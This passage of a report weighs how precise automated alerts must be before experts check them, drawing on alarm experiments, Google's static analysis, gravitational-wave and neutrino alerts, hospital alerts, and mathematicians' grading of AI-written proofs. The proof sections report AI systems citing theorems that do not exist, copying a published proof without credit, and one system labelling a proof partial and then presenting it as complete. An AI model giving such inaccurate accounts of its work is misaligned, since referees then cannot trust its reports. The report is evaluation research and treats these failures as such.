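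Manzey and colleagues describe frequent checking of poor alarms as "over-checking", but the scoring suggests that much of it was worthwhile. Students lost two points for a wrong decision and gained two for a right one, so catching a fault they would otherwise have ignored was worth four points. In the groups with a precision of 50 percent or lower, students who could check completed about 14 fewer supply orders per session than those who could not, which lost them about 21 points. With about 47 alarms per session, checking would break even at a precision of roughly 11 percent. Checking therefore gained students far more points than it lost them at 30 and 50 percent, and came close to breaking even at 10 percent. This estimate is rough because it compares different groups of students and assumes that they checked every alarm.

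The effect of the extra task also fits the break-even rule. Each check now took time from two other paying tasks instead of one, so responding to a low-precision alarm was less likely to be worthwhile. This matters for research claims because most experts who might check them already have full-time work.

Professionals may not show the cry-wolf effect even when many alarms are false. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 497 warnings of possible aircraft conflicts at five control centres and judged 47 percent of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore genuine ones or respond to them late. They had often acted before the alert sounded, so they were not relying on it alone. A comparison of five centres could miss a modest effect, but there was no sign that controllers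 widely ignored alerts.

### When right claims are rare

Experts who check every claim can still miss correct ones when correct claims are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a similar problem in 2005 with people searching for objects in pictures. When they reduced the share of pictures that contained a target from 50 to 1 percent, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a more extreme case, in which people playing a game searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the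 time.

Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers. Mathematicians who read dozens of wrong proofs in a row might also become more likely to dismiss a correct one, although reading a proof is very different from searching a picture.

The main cause seems to be that people demand more evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which people remained about as good at telling targets from other objects, but became less willing to say that a target was present and usually made fewer false reports.

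A stricter expert would therefore miss more right claims but accept fewer wrong ones, which is sometimes a good trade. In the previous section's running example, an expert who misses 7 percent of right claims and accepts 5 percent of wrong ones has a break-even precision of about 15 percent. If a stricter expert misses 30 percent of right claims but accepts only 1 percent of wrong ones, the break-even precision falls to about 10 percent. The same change would be a bad trade if the right claims included a proof of a famous conjecture, because missing that proof would do far more harm than accepting a few wrong claims.

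Feedback appears to strengthen the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues discuss experiments in which novices and experts identified abnormal blood cells. Both groups became less willing to call a cell abnormal when they learned after each decision whether it was right. Without this feedback, neither group changed significantly. One explanation is that people who are repeatedly told they were right to report nothing come to expect that there is nothing to find. An expert who finds fatal errors in one proof after another gets similar feedback, and rarely learns that a proof they rejected was correct. In a mammography experiment, researchers reversed the usual bias by giving people feedback that exaggerated how many cancers they had missed.

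Few remedies have worked well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Only inserting short periods when targets were common and people received feedback helped them find more of the rare targets, and it also led to more false reports. In the probe-trial experiments, people also searched pictures with known targets and were told afterwards whether they had found them. This reduced misses, but mainly for the kind of target in the added pictures. An organiser could similarly add proofs known to be correct to a referee's pile, but checking each one would take expert time away from new claims.

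### Losing concentration

People also miss rare events because their attention drifts. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for up to two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Their performance declined noticeably within the first half-hour. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering, which suggests that stricter standards don't fully explain the misses.

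This problem may be less serious for research claims. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments appear only briefly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A proof also remains available, so a tired mathematician can take a break and reread a difficult step. Some misses in laboratory searches are hasty responses, which people can correct when given a second chance. Referees usually have that chance before they send a report, but they may not use it if they have another twenty proofs to check.

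### When people stop checking

When a source is usually right, people may instead accept its output without checking, even when they have the information to spot a mistake. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students whose alarm had a precision of 90 percent usually accepted its warnings without checking, and they made the right decision on 87 percent of flagged containers. Students whose alarm had a precision of only 10 percent did better, at 98 percent, because they checked more.

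Schuler combined results from 22 studies to estimate how this behaviour changes with precision. For every ten percentage points of extra precision, the share of alarms that people accepted without checking rose by about seven points, and the share that they checked fell by about five. These trends imply that people accept alarms unchecked more often than they check them once precision exceeds about 70 percent. This threshold is close to Wickens and Dixon's estimate, but the two measure different things. It is uncertain because only three articles supplied data on how often people checked alarms.

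Schuler considers this behaviour appropriate because it matches the point at which aids become useful, but a useful aid can still need checking. In the previous section's example, an expert should keep checking until claims are 97.5 percent likely to be right. Trusting a claim that is 70 percent likely to be right brings an expected loss of $12,000, while checking it costs $1,000. Better AI systems could therefore lead to more harmful mistakes for a while, if experts stop checking long before errors are rare enough to ignore.

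People watch a system less closely when it has not failed for some time. They can also be slow to notice that a system has improved. Schuler reviews experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues in which people classified underwater vessels with help from an aid whose reliability changed between 55 and 95 percent. People who started with the poor aid increased their use of it slowly after it improved, while those who started with the good aid changed their behaviour more when it got worse. An expert whose opinion of AI proofs comes from an older model may similarly underrate a newer one for some time.

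### Showing how likely a claim is to be right

Telling people how often a source is right can help them decide what to check. Schuler tested this by telling some participants how accurate an alarm was, while others had to learn from experience. The informed participants adjusted their behaviour slightly faster. The gain may be larger when experience takes longer to acquire. Participants in these experiments could learn from dozens of alarms in one session, while an expert who needs a day to check each proof might take months to learn as much about an AI system.

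Experts can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which claims to check first. Manzey and colleagues gave students practice with the alarm and then a table of its exact error rates, but students in the first experiment still had no way to tell genuine alarms from false ones. A more useful design is a *likelihood alarm*, which gives different signals for probable and merely possible problems. Manzey and colleagues cite earlier work by Wiczorek and Manzey in which such alarms significantly improved decisions when people had no other information. The equivalent for research would be a separate confidence rating for each claim, but these ratings could also encourage automation bias. If an AI system labels a proof "95 percent", some readers will probably skip the check, which is dangerous if the system's ratings are too high.

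### How far the results apply to experts

None of these experiments asked people to check research claims, which can take far longer. A working day spent on a proof is about 3,600 times as long as an eight-second check, so the students' willingness to check alarms with a precision of 10 percent tells us little about mathematicians. The students' checks also gave the right answer every time, whereas an expert can spend a day on a proof and still be unsure.

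The students also had to deal with every alarm until the session ended. Someone in a laboratory who ignores one alarm still hears the next and may notice if the alarm improves, whereas an expert can stop reading a source for good. The cry-wolf effect may therefore last longer among experts, although those who keep reading may judge each claim better than students would.

The air traffic controllers are the most encouraging example, but they were responsible for the aircraft and had to watch them anyway. Mathematicians have no duty to check unsolicited AI proofs. They are more like volunteer software maintainers, who can refuse to accept more bug reports. Even professionals with a duty to respond do not always do so. Doctors, for example, override many of the automatic warnings from hospital computers.

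## Precision targets in established alert systems

Programmers, astronomers and doctors have received automated alerts for decades. Some builders of these systems have published their target precision, or enough data to work out what precision their users accept. The figures range from 100 percent for some warnings to programmers to about 2 percent for the least certain alerts to astronomers.

### Warnings to programmers

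A *static analysis* tool checks a program's source code for likely mistakes without running it. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, published in 2018, describes how many false positives Google allows in these tools' reports. Google allows none in reports that appear in the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, because these reports stop a programmer's work until the problem is fixed. It allows up to 10 percent in reports that appear as comments during code review, when a colleague reads a change before it joins the shared code.

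Google counts *effective false positives*, its term for reports that lead to no useful action. These include reports of real faults that the programmer doesn't understand and does nothing about, but not mistaken reports that prompt the programmer to make the code clearer. The target of 90 percent precision therefore means that 90 percent of reports should be worth acting on.

Programmers enforce the limit by clicking "Please fix" or "Not useful" on reports. If "Not useful" clicks exceed 10 percent of "Please fix" clicks for any tool, Google switches that tool off until its author improves it. In January 2018 people clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times, so the system as a whole was well within the limit. These counts leave out anyone who ignored a report without clicking. One of the engineers first chose 10 percent "somewhat arbitrarily", and it turned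 out to suit developers and match the cut-offs at other companies.

Google had already failed three times with an older tool, FindBugs. In 2006 it listed the tool's warnings on a web page that few engineers visited. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings. They filed bug reports for 44 percent but fixed only 16 percent, because many of the faults, though real, were too minor to fix. Google then posted the warnings as comments in code review but stopped in 2011, partly because effective false positives had made developers lose confidence in the tool.

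Coverity, which had licensed its bug-finding tool to about 700 customers by the end of 2009, tolerated slightly more errors. Its founders and engineers report in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* that false-positive rates above 30 percent "easily cause problems" and led people to ignore the tool. They aimed for less than 20 percent. Users who distrusted the tool labelled complicated but correct reports as false, which lowered their trust further. The first few reports mattered most, and if about the first three were all wrong, people tended to dismiss the whole tool.

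Some correct reports also did damage, because users usually called a report false if they did not understand it. For years Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors, which are mistakes in how parts of a program interact when they run at the same time. The tool could find these errors, but many users could not follow the explanations. Experts may also call a correct AI proof false if they cannot follow it.

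Both companies' targets are far above a simple estimate of break-even precision. If a warning takes five minutes to check and a correct one saves an hour of work later, checking breaks even at a precision of about 8 percent. One reason for the higher targets is that bugs are easy to find. Google's engineers still had plenty of simple, precise checks to add, so programmers could have spent the time they gave to doubtful warnings on better ones. The number of warnings matters too. Google's system analysed about 50,000 code changes a day, so one false warning per change, at two minutes each, would waste nearly 1,700 hours daily, the full-time work of about 200 programmers.

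Programmers accept more false positives when they have chosen to look for a particular kind of problem. Google lets teams switch on about 70 optional analyses, some of which would be too noisy to show everybody, and has specialists vet the results of some security and privacy checks. O'Callahan (2017), in *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, describes developers on various projects "ploughing through reams of false positives" in case some warnings were real. When he was a student, researchers assumed that nobody would use a noisy tool, and he was not sure what had changed. The 10 percent limit is therefore best read as a rule for warnings that everybody sees by default.

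### Gravitational-wave alerts

Gravitational waves are faint ripples in space. The ones detected so far come from pairs of black holes or neutron stars that spiral together and merge. The LIGO detectors in the United States, Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan search for them jointly and send public alerts within minutes, so telescopes can look for light from the same event before it fades.

*Data Analysis*, part of LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA's guide for astronomers, describes two grades of alert. The collaboration sets their thresholds by *false-alarm rate*, which is how often noise alone would produce a candidate at least as convincing. "Significant" alerts from the searches for mergers should include about one false alarm a month, while "low-significance" alerts may include up to ten a day. Scientists vet every significant alert, usually within a day, and retract it if the data turn out to be faulty,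 but they don't vet low-significance alerts.

Several programs search the same data, and each additional one could add false alarms. *PyCBC Live Search for Compact Binary Mergers* (2026) explains that the collaboration therefore tightens each program's false-alarm limit as others join, to keep the total at one a month. An organisation that receives claims from several AI systems could divide its experts' time among them in a similar way.

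At a fixed false-alarm rate, precision depends on how many real events the detectors pick up. With one false alarm a month, precision is 50 percent if they pick up one real merger a month and 91 percent if they pick up ten. As the detectors become more sensitive, they pick up more mergers, so precision rises without any change to the threshold.

The collaboration later reanalyses its data with better calibration and more background measurements, which provides a check on the original alerts. *GWTC-5.0* (2026) covers April 2024 to January 2025, when the detectors produced 114 significant alerts and scientists retracted 9 of them. The later analysis confirmed 94 under a strict standard and rated 5 more as probably real, so precision was between 82 and 87 percent. It may have been somewhat lower, because the collaboration estimates that about 12 percent of candidates meeting the strict standard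 are noise. *GWTC-4.0* (2025) gives a similar result for the preceding period, when 77 of 93 significant alerts met the strict standard.

These figures seem to contradict another page of the guide, LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA's *Observing Capabilities*, which says that most public alerts do not end up as confident detections. That statement accompanies predictions based on an earlier observing run, but it is still true if low-significance alerts are included. Of the 1,706 low-significance alerts between April 2024 and January 2025, the later analysis rated only 39, or about 2 percent, as probably real.

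The collaboration also estimates how many real signals its filters miss, which few users of AI research claims can do. It adds simulated signals to the data and counts how many the search programs find. From these tests, *GWTC-5.0* estimates that about 32 real signals remain among the 1,725 candidates that the later analysis rated as probably noise, so finding one would take about 54 checks. *GstLAL O4 Online Results* (2026), a report on one of the search programs, found that significant alerts caught 88 percent of the events that later met the strict false-alarm limit.

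A precision of 2 percent can still be acceptable if a computer does the checking. IceCube, a neutrino detector at the South Pole, automatically searches its data for particles that arrived at about the same time and from the same direction as each gravitational-wave alert. *IceCube Real-time Searches for High-energy Neutrinos Coincident with LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA Gravitational-Wave Alerts* (2026) covers 85 significant and 945 low-significance candidates from one observing period. Checking an extra candidate this way takes some computing time, whereas checking it with a telescope would take part of a night.

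Most astronomers who follow these alerts hope to see light from the merger, as they did in 2017 when two neutron stars merged. If an alert counts as a success only when someone sees that light, the precision of the alerts from April 2024 to January 2025 was zero, because nobody reported a confident sighting for any of them. All the new detections that the collaboration studied in detail looked like pairs of black holes, which astronomers generally expect to merge without visible light.

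### Gold and bronze neutrinos

IceCube also sends out its own alerts about neutrinos, which are particles that pass through almost everything. A few of the most energetic neutrinos come from distant galaxies, but most of the others that IceCube detects come from collisions in the Earth's atmosphere. A single detection rarely shows which kind it is, so IceCube sorts its main alerts into gold and bronze by the probability that the neutrino has a cosmic origin.

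The current figures are from *IceCube Neutrino Observatory*, a page on GCN, NASA's network for circulating astronomical alerts. About 50 percent of gold alerts should be cosmic. The usual figure for bronze is 30 percent, but that includes gold alerts, which also pass the bronze threshold. Bronze alerts alone should be about 15 percent cosmic. IceCube sends about 10 gold and 16 bronze alerts a year, so 7 or 8 of the 26 should be cosmic.

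| Alert | Number sent | Probably real | Checks per real signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational wave, significant | 114 in about ten months | 87% | 1.2 |
| Gravitational wave, low-significance | 1,706 in about ten months | 2% | 44 |
| Neutrino, gold | 10 a year | 50% | 2 |
| Neutrino, bronze only | 16 a year | 15% | 7 |

Grading lets each team apply its own break-even precision. A team with a heavily booked telescope can follow only gold alerts, while one with time to spare can follow both gold and bronze. Grading also shows when bronze alerts are much less precise than the combined figure. A team with a break-even precision of 20 percent that knew only the combined figure of 30 percent might follow every alert, even if the precision of bronze alerts was below 20 percent.

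Each alert also comes with a probability, which is the expected share of cosmic neutrinos among all similar events with *at least* that much energy. More energetic neutrinos are more likely to be cosmic, so this number is usually too high for the event itself. For bronze-only alerts it averages about 30 percent, twice their actual precision. Blaufuss (2025), in *IceCube-250831A*, announced a bronze alert and gave the average purity of bronze alerts as 30 percent, which an astronomer could easily mistake for the chance that the new neutrino was cosmic. An AI system that labels its proofs with probabilities could mislead readers in the same way if it gives the average for all proofs above some score instead of that proof's own chance of being correct.

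Astronomers check a neutrino alert by pointing a telescope at a patch of sky. A team using a one-metre telescope in California reported through GCN that it began observing about 13.5 hours after an alert in July 2025 and covered 77 percent of the probable location. If a telescope spent an hour on each of the year's 26 alerts, the observations would take about three nights.

A successful check of an uncertain alert can be very valuable. In September 2017 an IceCube neutrino alert led astronomers to a flaring *blazar*, a galaxy whose central black hole shoots a jet of matter towards the Earth. This was the first compelling link between a high-energy neutrino and a particular blazar. IceCube was then sending only about six such alerts a year. In 2019 it revised its criteria and raised the number to about 30, according to *Improvements in the Reconstruction of IceCube Realtime Alerts* (2025).

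### Warnings in hospitals

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, for example because two drugs interact. These alerts have no widely agreed precision target. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed studies in which doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug alerts. An overridden alert may still have been correct, because the doctor may have already known about the interaction and decided that the drug was worth the risk, or may have dismissed an alert that deserved attention.

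Repetition makes doctors less responsive to reminders. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied primary care clinicians who received reminders about their patients' care. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 percent for each additional reminder in the same visit. It also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, which can be correct but tell the doctor nothing new.

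Doctors have more reason to check warnings about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a model sold by Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, on 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 of them and missed 67 percent of the patients who had sepsis. Its precision was about 12 percent. Since sepsis kills many patients and a doctor can often assess a patient in minutes, checking alerts at that precision could be worthwhile if they led doctors to treat patients they would otherwise have missed. But doctors had already recognised many of the cases, and only 183 alerts, fewer than 3 percent, concerned patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

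Doctors in some hospitals do respond to imperfect sepsis alerts. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) followed a different model at five hospitals for two years. Clinicians evaluated 89 percent of its alerts, although they confirmed only 38 percent of those they evaluated, a rate that would have led Coverity's customers to abandon a tool.

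### Why astronomers accept more errors than programmers

Astronomers follow up neutrino alerts that are wrong at least half the time, while programmers reject tools that are wrong a third of the time. The real gap is wider, because the two fields define success differently. IceCube counts an alert as right if the neutrino is cosmic, even if no telescope finds its source. Google counts an alert as a false positive if it leads to nothing useful, and most neutrino alerts would be false positives by that standard.

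Much of the difference comes from how valuable a correct alert is compared with the effort of checking it. If a tool misses a programming mistake, a colleague or a test may still catch it, and many mistakes do little harm anyway. Light from a cosmic explosion may fade within days, and no later observation can recover it. At a precision of 15 percent, following every bronze alert makes sense if finding a cosmic neutrino is worth about seven times as much as an hour or so of telescope time. Many astronomers would probably agree that it is, since one such alert led to the blazar.

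Astronomers also have more control over what they check. They choose which alerts to receive, and each alert comes with a grade and an estimated error rate. Google's programmers see warnings in the middle of other work, whether or not they asked for them. An occasional AI proof of a famous conjecture resembles a neutrino alert, while a steady stream of minor AI lemmas resembles compiler warnings. Applying Google's 90 percent to such proofs or IceCube's 15 percent to the lemmas would be a mistake.

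These records don't show how much of people's impatience comes from low precision and how much from the number of alerts. The two usually change together, because a looser threshold lets through more alerts and a larger share of them are wrong. Coverity's customers may have given up because 30 percent of the reports were false, or because the list was long and so contained too many false reports. Astronomers tolerate low precision, but they receive only 26 of these neutrino alerts a year. The repeated reminders in Ancker and colleagues' study were both more numerous and less informative.

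Laboratory evidence suggests that precision matters by itself. In the chemical plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students with the least precise alarm also heard the fewest alarms by design, so the number of alarms cannot explain why they ignored more of them. But those students heard dozens of alarms in a session, not thousands a day. An AI system whose proofs are right half the time might be welcome if it sent 26 a year, but if it sent 26,000, experts could check only a small fraction, and each proof would have to compete with the most promising ones for their time.

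## What mathematicians found when they checked AI-written proofs

Mathematicians have a much shorter record with AI proofs than astronomers have with alerts, and most of it is successes. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote a 2026 lecture in which Tao observed that "successes are announced and failures are not". Nobody can work out a system's precision from its successes alone. Google DeepMind and First Proof have published more useful evidence, because their experts graded whole batches of AI answers and reported the failures too.

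### Ten solutions that were already in print

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems grew out of a useful literature search. Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, recounts that the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing Bloom's database when he noticed a problem that looked too easy to be open. He gave it to ChatGPT, which found a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find old solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

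The mistake in the announcement was about novelty, so checking the logic of these solutions would not have exposed it. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, explain that "open" in Bloom's database means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and did not find one. If success means a new proof, the precision of OpenAI's ten claims was zero. But all ten failures had the same cause, so an expert tracking OpenAI's claims should count them as much less than ten separate failures.

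Later claims of novelty also failed. People on social media briefly credited GPT-5.2 Pro with solving problem 333, until Google DeepMind's team pointed out that the solution was already in the literature. Litt told Howlett that "certain corners of the Internet" had vastly overhyped every result. It is hard to tell how much of the resulting distrust comes from the October announcement, because some mathematicians were wary of OpenAI for other reasons. The host of the blog Silicon Reckoner, introducing Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, wrote that readers of Karen Hao's book about the company might already be suspicious of anything OpenAI claims about mathematics.

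The episode also made the database much better known. By February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 of its problems marked as solved, mostly by finding old papers.

### Google DeepMind's sweep of 700 problems

From 2 to 9 December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, an AI system built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom's database then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and has its own verifier, which marked 212 of the answers as potentially correct.

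A team of mathematicians, most of whom were not specialists in the relevant fields, then went through the 212 answers. They worked quickly, accepting that some of their judgements would be wrong, and cut the list to 27. Specialists examined those 27 carefully and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new. The team gave definite verdicts on 200 answers and marked the other 12 as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended.

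| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for the wrong question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended question, but already solved | 9 | 4.5% |
| Correct for the intended question and apparently new | 4 | 2% |

Of the answers that passed Aletheia's verifier, 31.5 percent were correct proofs, 6.5 percent were correct and answered the intended question, and 2 percent met both conditions and were also new. A quick reading by non-specialists cut the number of answers specialists had to examine for each one that solved the intended problem from about 15 to about two. Feng and colleagues report no grades for the other 488 problems, so the number of correct answers the verifier rejected is unknown.

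The team's specialists thought that none of the four new results would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. The most interesting one, a solution to problem 1051, later led to a paper in which mathematicians and AI systems generalised it. The sweep was probably a poor use of the experts' time if the goal was new theorems, but it was a very informative test of Aletheia. On Tao's advice, the team reported Aletheia's failure rates prominently. The team argues that people who say AI accelerates science usually count the problems it solved quickly and leave out the hours experts spent on wrong or unoriginal answers.

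### Why the literature took longer than the logic

The longest and hardest part of the sweep was finding out whether a correct solution already existed and whether it addressed the problem Erdős had in mind. A search for earlier solutions, unlike a proof check, has no definite end, because failing to find a paper doesn't prove that none exists.

The earlier solution may also be somewhere nobody would think to look. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper solves Erdős problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have realized it. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese contest that helped select an Olympiad team. Feng and colleagues once counted nine new solutions instead of four. Their totals fell as they searched the literature, after they showed the solutions to outside experts, and again after publication. None of these reductions came from an error in the mathematics.

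It is harder to tell whether an AI-written proof is new when the problem is easy. If an AI system can solve an old problem in a few lines, a mathematician may well have done so decades ago and not thought it worth publishing. Feng and colleagues consider this plausible for every solution they could not find in print. An AI system may also reproduce a proof from its training data without attribution. The team read Aletheia's reasoning logs and saw no sign of direct copying, but they could not rule out indirect copying this way.

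In most of the 50 cases where Aletheia correctly answered the wrong question, it had misread a technical term because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. "Convolution", for example, can refer to two different operations in number theory. Adding the definitions to each prompt would have taken almost no effort and might have spared the graders many of these answers, although Aletheia might have produced wrong proofs instead. Other cases were much harder to prevent. Bloom's database had copied problem 75 accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated his own problem there. Aletheia correctly solved the misstated version, which was not trivial, and the team learned of the mistake only from outside experts.

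### First Proof's first round

Nobody knows in advance which Erdős problems have solutions. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty in *First Proof* by choosing ten questions from their own research, in fields ranging from stochastic analysis to numerical linear algebra. They had solved each one in about five pages or less and had kept the solutions private. In early February 2026 they published the questions and invited anybody to try them with AI, then released their own solutions about a week later.

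The organisers had set no formal grading scheme, and within days they received a flood of claimed solutions, many from people who could not tell whether they were correct. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Howlett that a model would produce a solution 90 percent of the time and sound confident about it. A partial solution to one of the questions was also online, in an archived copy of an organiser's website.

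OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and published an attempt at each on 14 February. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) estimated that at least five of the proofs had a high chance of being correct, with several others still under review. OpenAI had initially thought its proof of problem 2 was likely correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analyses.

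Even this estimate doesn't measure the model's precision on its own. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and they asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented on them. For some problems they also chose the best of several attempts, so they had filtered the proofs before anyone outside OpenAI read them. Even so, one proof that OpenAI considered likely to be correct turned out to be wrong.

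Google DeepMind's Aletheia produced two answers to problem 7, which *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines in detail. One is valid and the other contains a well-hidden fatal error, so a reader who had confirmed the valid proof would have learned little about the flawed one.

### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

First Proof's organisers ran the second round themselves, from late May to June 2026. Abouzaid and colleagues tested four systems on ten new problems, each with an unpublished solution of at most eight pages. Every system had 24 hours, received no human help, and could submit up to twelve pages per problem. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself, and the other three were *harnesses*, programs that call existing models many times to plan, write and check an answer.

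The organisers had first tried the problems on several weaker models, which solved none of the final ten. They also discarded one problem whose solution followed immediately from a published result, and another after an AI search found a paper that nearly answered it. The final ten were therefore harder for AI than a random sample of lemmas from mathematicians' work.

Thirty specialists graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them, and each proof had two or three graders. They could call a proof essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. The editors then combined the reports into one verdict for each proof. In the table, a proof passes if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

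| System | Proofs | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 67% | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 50% | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 50% | $117 |
| Momus | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10% | $1,014 |

In total, 17 of the 39 proofs passed, a precision of 44 percent, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof. ProofCouncil produced only nine proofs because technical errors at OpenAI stopped it from answering problem 6. Technical faults also corrupted part of the run of Princeton University's system, Momus.

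How long a problem had taken mathematicians to solve was a poor predictor of whether AI could solve it. Problem 6 took two mathematicians four to five months, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, which took its author about two weeks of part-time work. Whether the literature contained a similar result was a better predictor. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a published proof of a closely related theorem. Experts estimating the probability that an AI proof is correct may therefore do better to consider what published proofs the AI could have adapted than how hard the problem looks.

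Some of the errors were plain to a specialist. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 4 relied on a theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. Its answer to problem 5 contained a subtler error. It cited a real result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only *almost* everywhere, and this concealed the main difficulty of the problem. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate. Non-specialists reading quickly, as in the Erdős sweep, might well have accepted the proof.

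Proofs could also pass despite serious citation faults. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 followed the published proof line by line in places, down to the labels, and never mentioned the paper. The editors thought a journal would probably have rejected a human author's submission immediately for this, but they had told referees to pass any comprehensible and correct proof, however bad its citations.

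### Few systems admitted defeat

No system in the second round chose to leave a problem unanswered, but four of the 22 failed proofs were openly marked as incomplete, two from Momus and one each from ProofCouncil and UCLA's system. Momus also introduced a fifth proof as a partial solution, then continued as if it were complete. An honest warning at the top can save a referee much of the work, because the referee doesn't have to search for the gap.

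The editors' summaries mention no such admission in any of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five failed proofs. This may be partly because OpenAI told the model in its prompt to "not return until a complete proof is achieved". People who want a system to abstain should at least not tell it to keep going until it has a proof.

Abstentions did appear in the third round, in October 2026, when First Proof penalised wrong answers for the first time. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that Siege, a harness from Anthropic, submitted nothing for some of the ten problems, while GPT-6 Astra answered all ten. Abstaining improves precision only if the answers a system holds back are wrong more often than those it submits. The scores can't show whether abstaining improved Siege's precision, because the referees graded only what it submitted.

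### What a more expensive system saves

In the second round, the ProofCouncil harness mainly used GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI also entered by itself. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that the harness solved six of the nine problems it completed, while the model alone solved four of the same nine. The harness cost about thirty times as much to run as the model alone.

Suppose that each proof takes $1,000 of expert time to check, as in the earlier examples. The total cost of generating and checking all nine proofs then works out to about $2,030 per correct proof with ProofCouncil and $2,280 with the model alone. ProofCouncil cost more to run but less overall because the experts read fewer wrong proofs for each correct one. In October, the costs per correct proof were about $1,320 for ProofCouncil and $1,430 for GPT-6 Astra alone. If a check costs only $100, the model alone is cheaper in both rounds.

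### When experts disagree

Experts can understand the same proof and still disagree about whether it is correct. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution to Erdős problem 1051. At an important step, the proof relied on "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences" without giving details. Four graders considered the theorems familiar enough to omit the details. The fifth thought the step too loose and marked the proof incorrect. They debated the step but could not agree, so Feng and colleagues published a solution from another run of Aletheia.

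Neither side had necessarily made a mistake. Every written proof leaves out some steps, and readers have to judge whether they could easily fill them in, which depends partly on what they already know. When a human author leaves out a step, a referee can ask for the details and see whether the author has them. A referee can also ask an AI system, but somebody then has to check the reply, which may be fluent and still contain a new error.

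In its second round, First Proof told its referees to count such a gap as minor if they were confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to review the correction. This test seems to have worked fairly well, because the editors' summaries describe no proof that one referee would have passed and another failed.

The referees still often disagreed about the exact grade or the faults they found. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used their reports to build a test for AI verifiers. It kept 16 of 29 proofs, after leaving out one system with many errors and any proofs on which the referees disagreed. Borderline proofs can also take a lot of time to judge. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 relied on a "fact" that it wrongly claimed was in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true, spent a long time looking for a proof, and debated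 whether to reject the answer or ask for major revisions. The editors rejected it.

The measured precision depends heavily on which grades count as correct. Only 5 of the 39 proofs, or 13 percent, were essentially flawless. Counting proofs that needed minor revisions raises precision to 44 percent, and also counting those that needed major revisions raises it to 51 percent. A proof can pass without fully answering the question. Problem 3 asked for which probabilities a certain inequality holds, and ProofCouncil's solution passed although it settled only some of them, but the human solution was also incomplete.

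### Where later models stand

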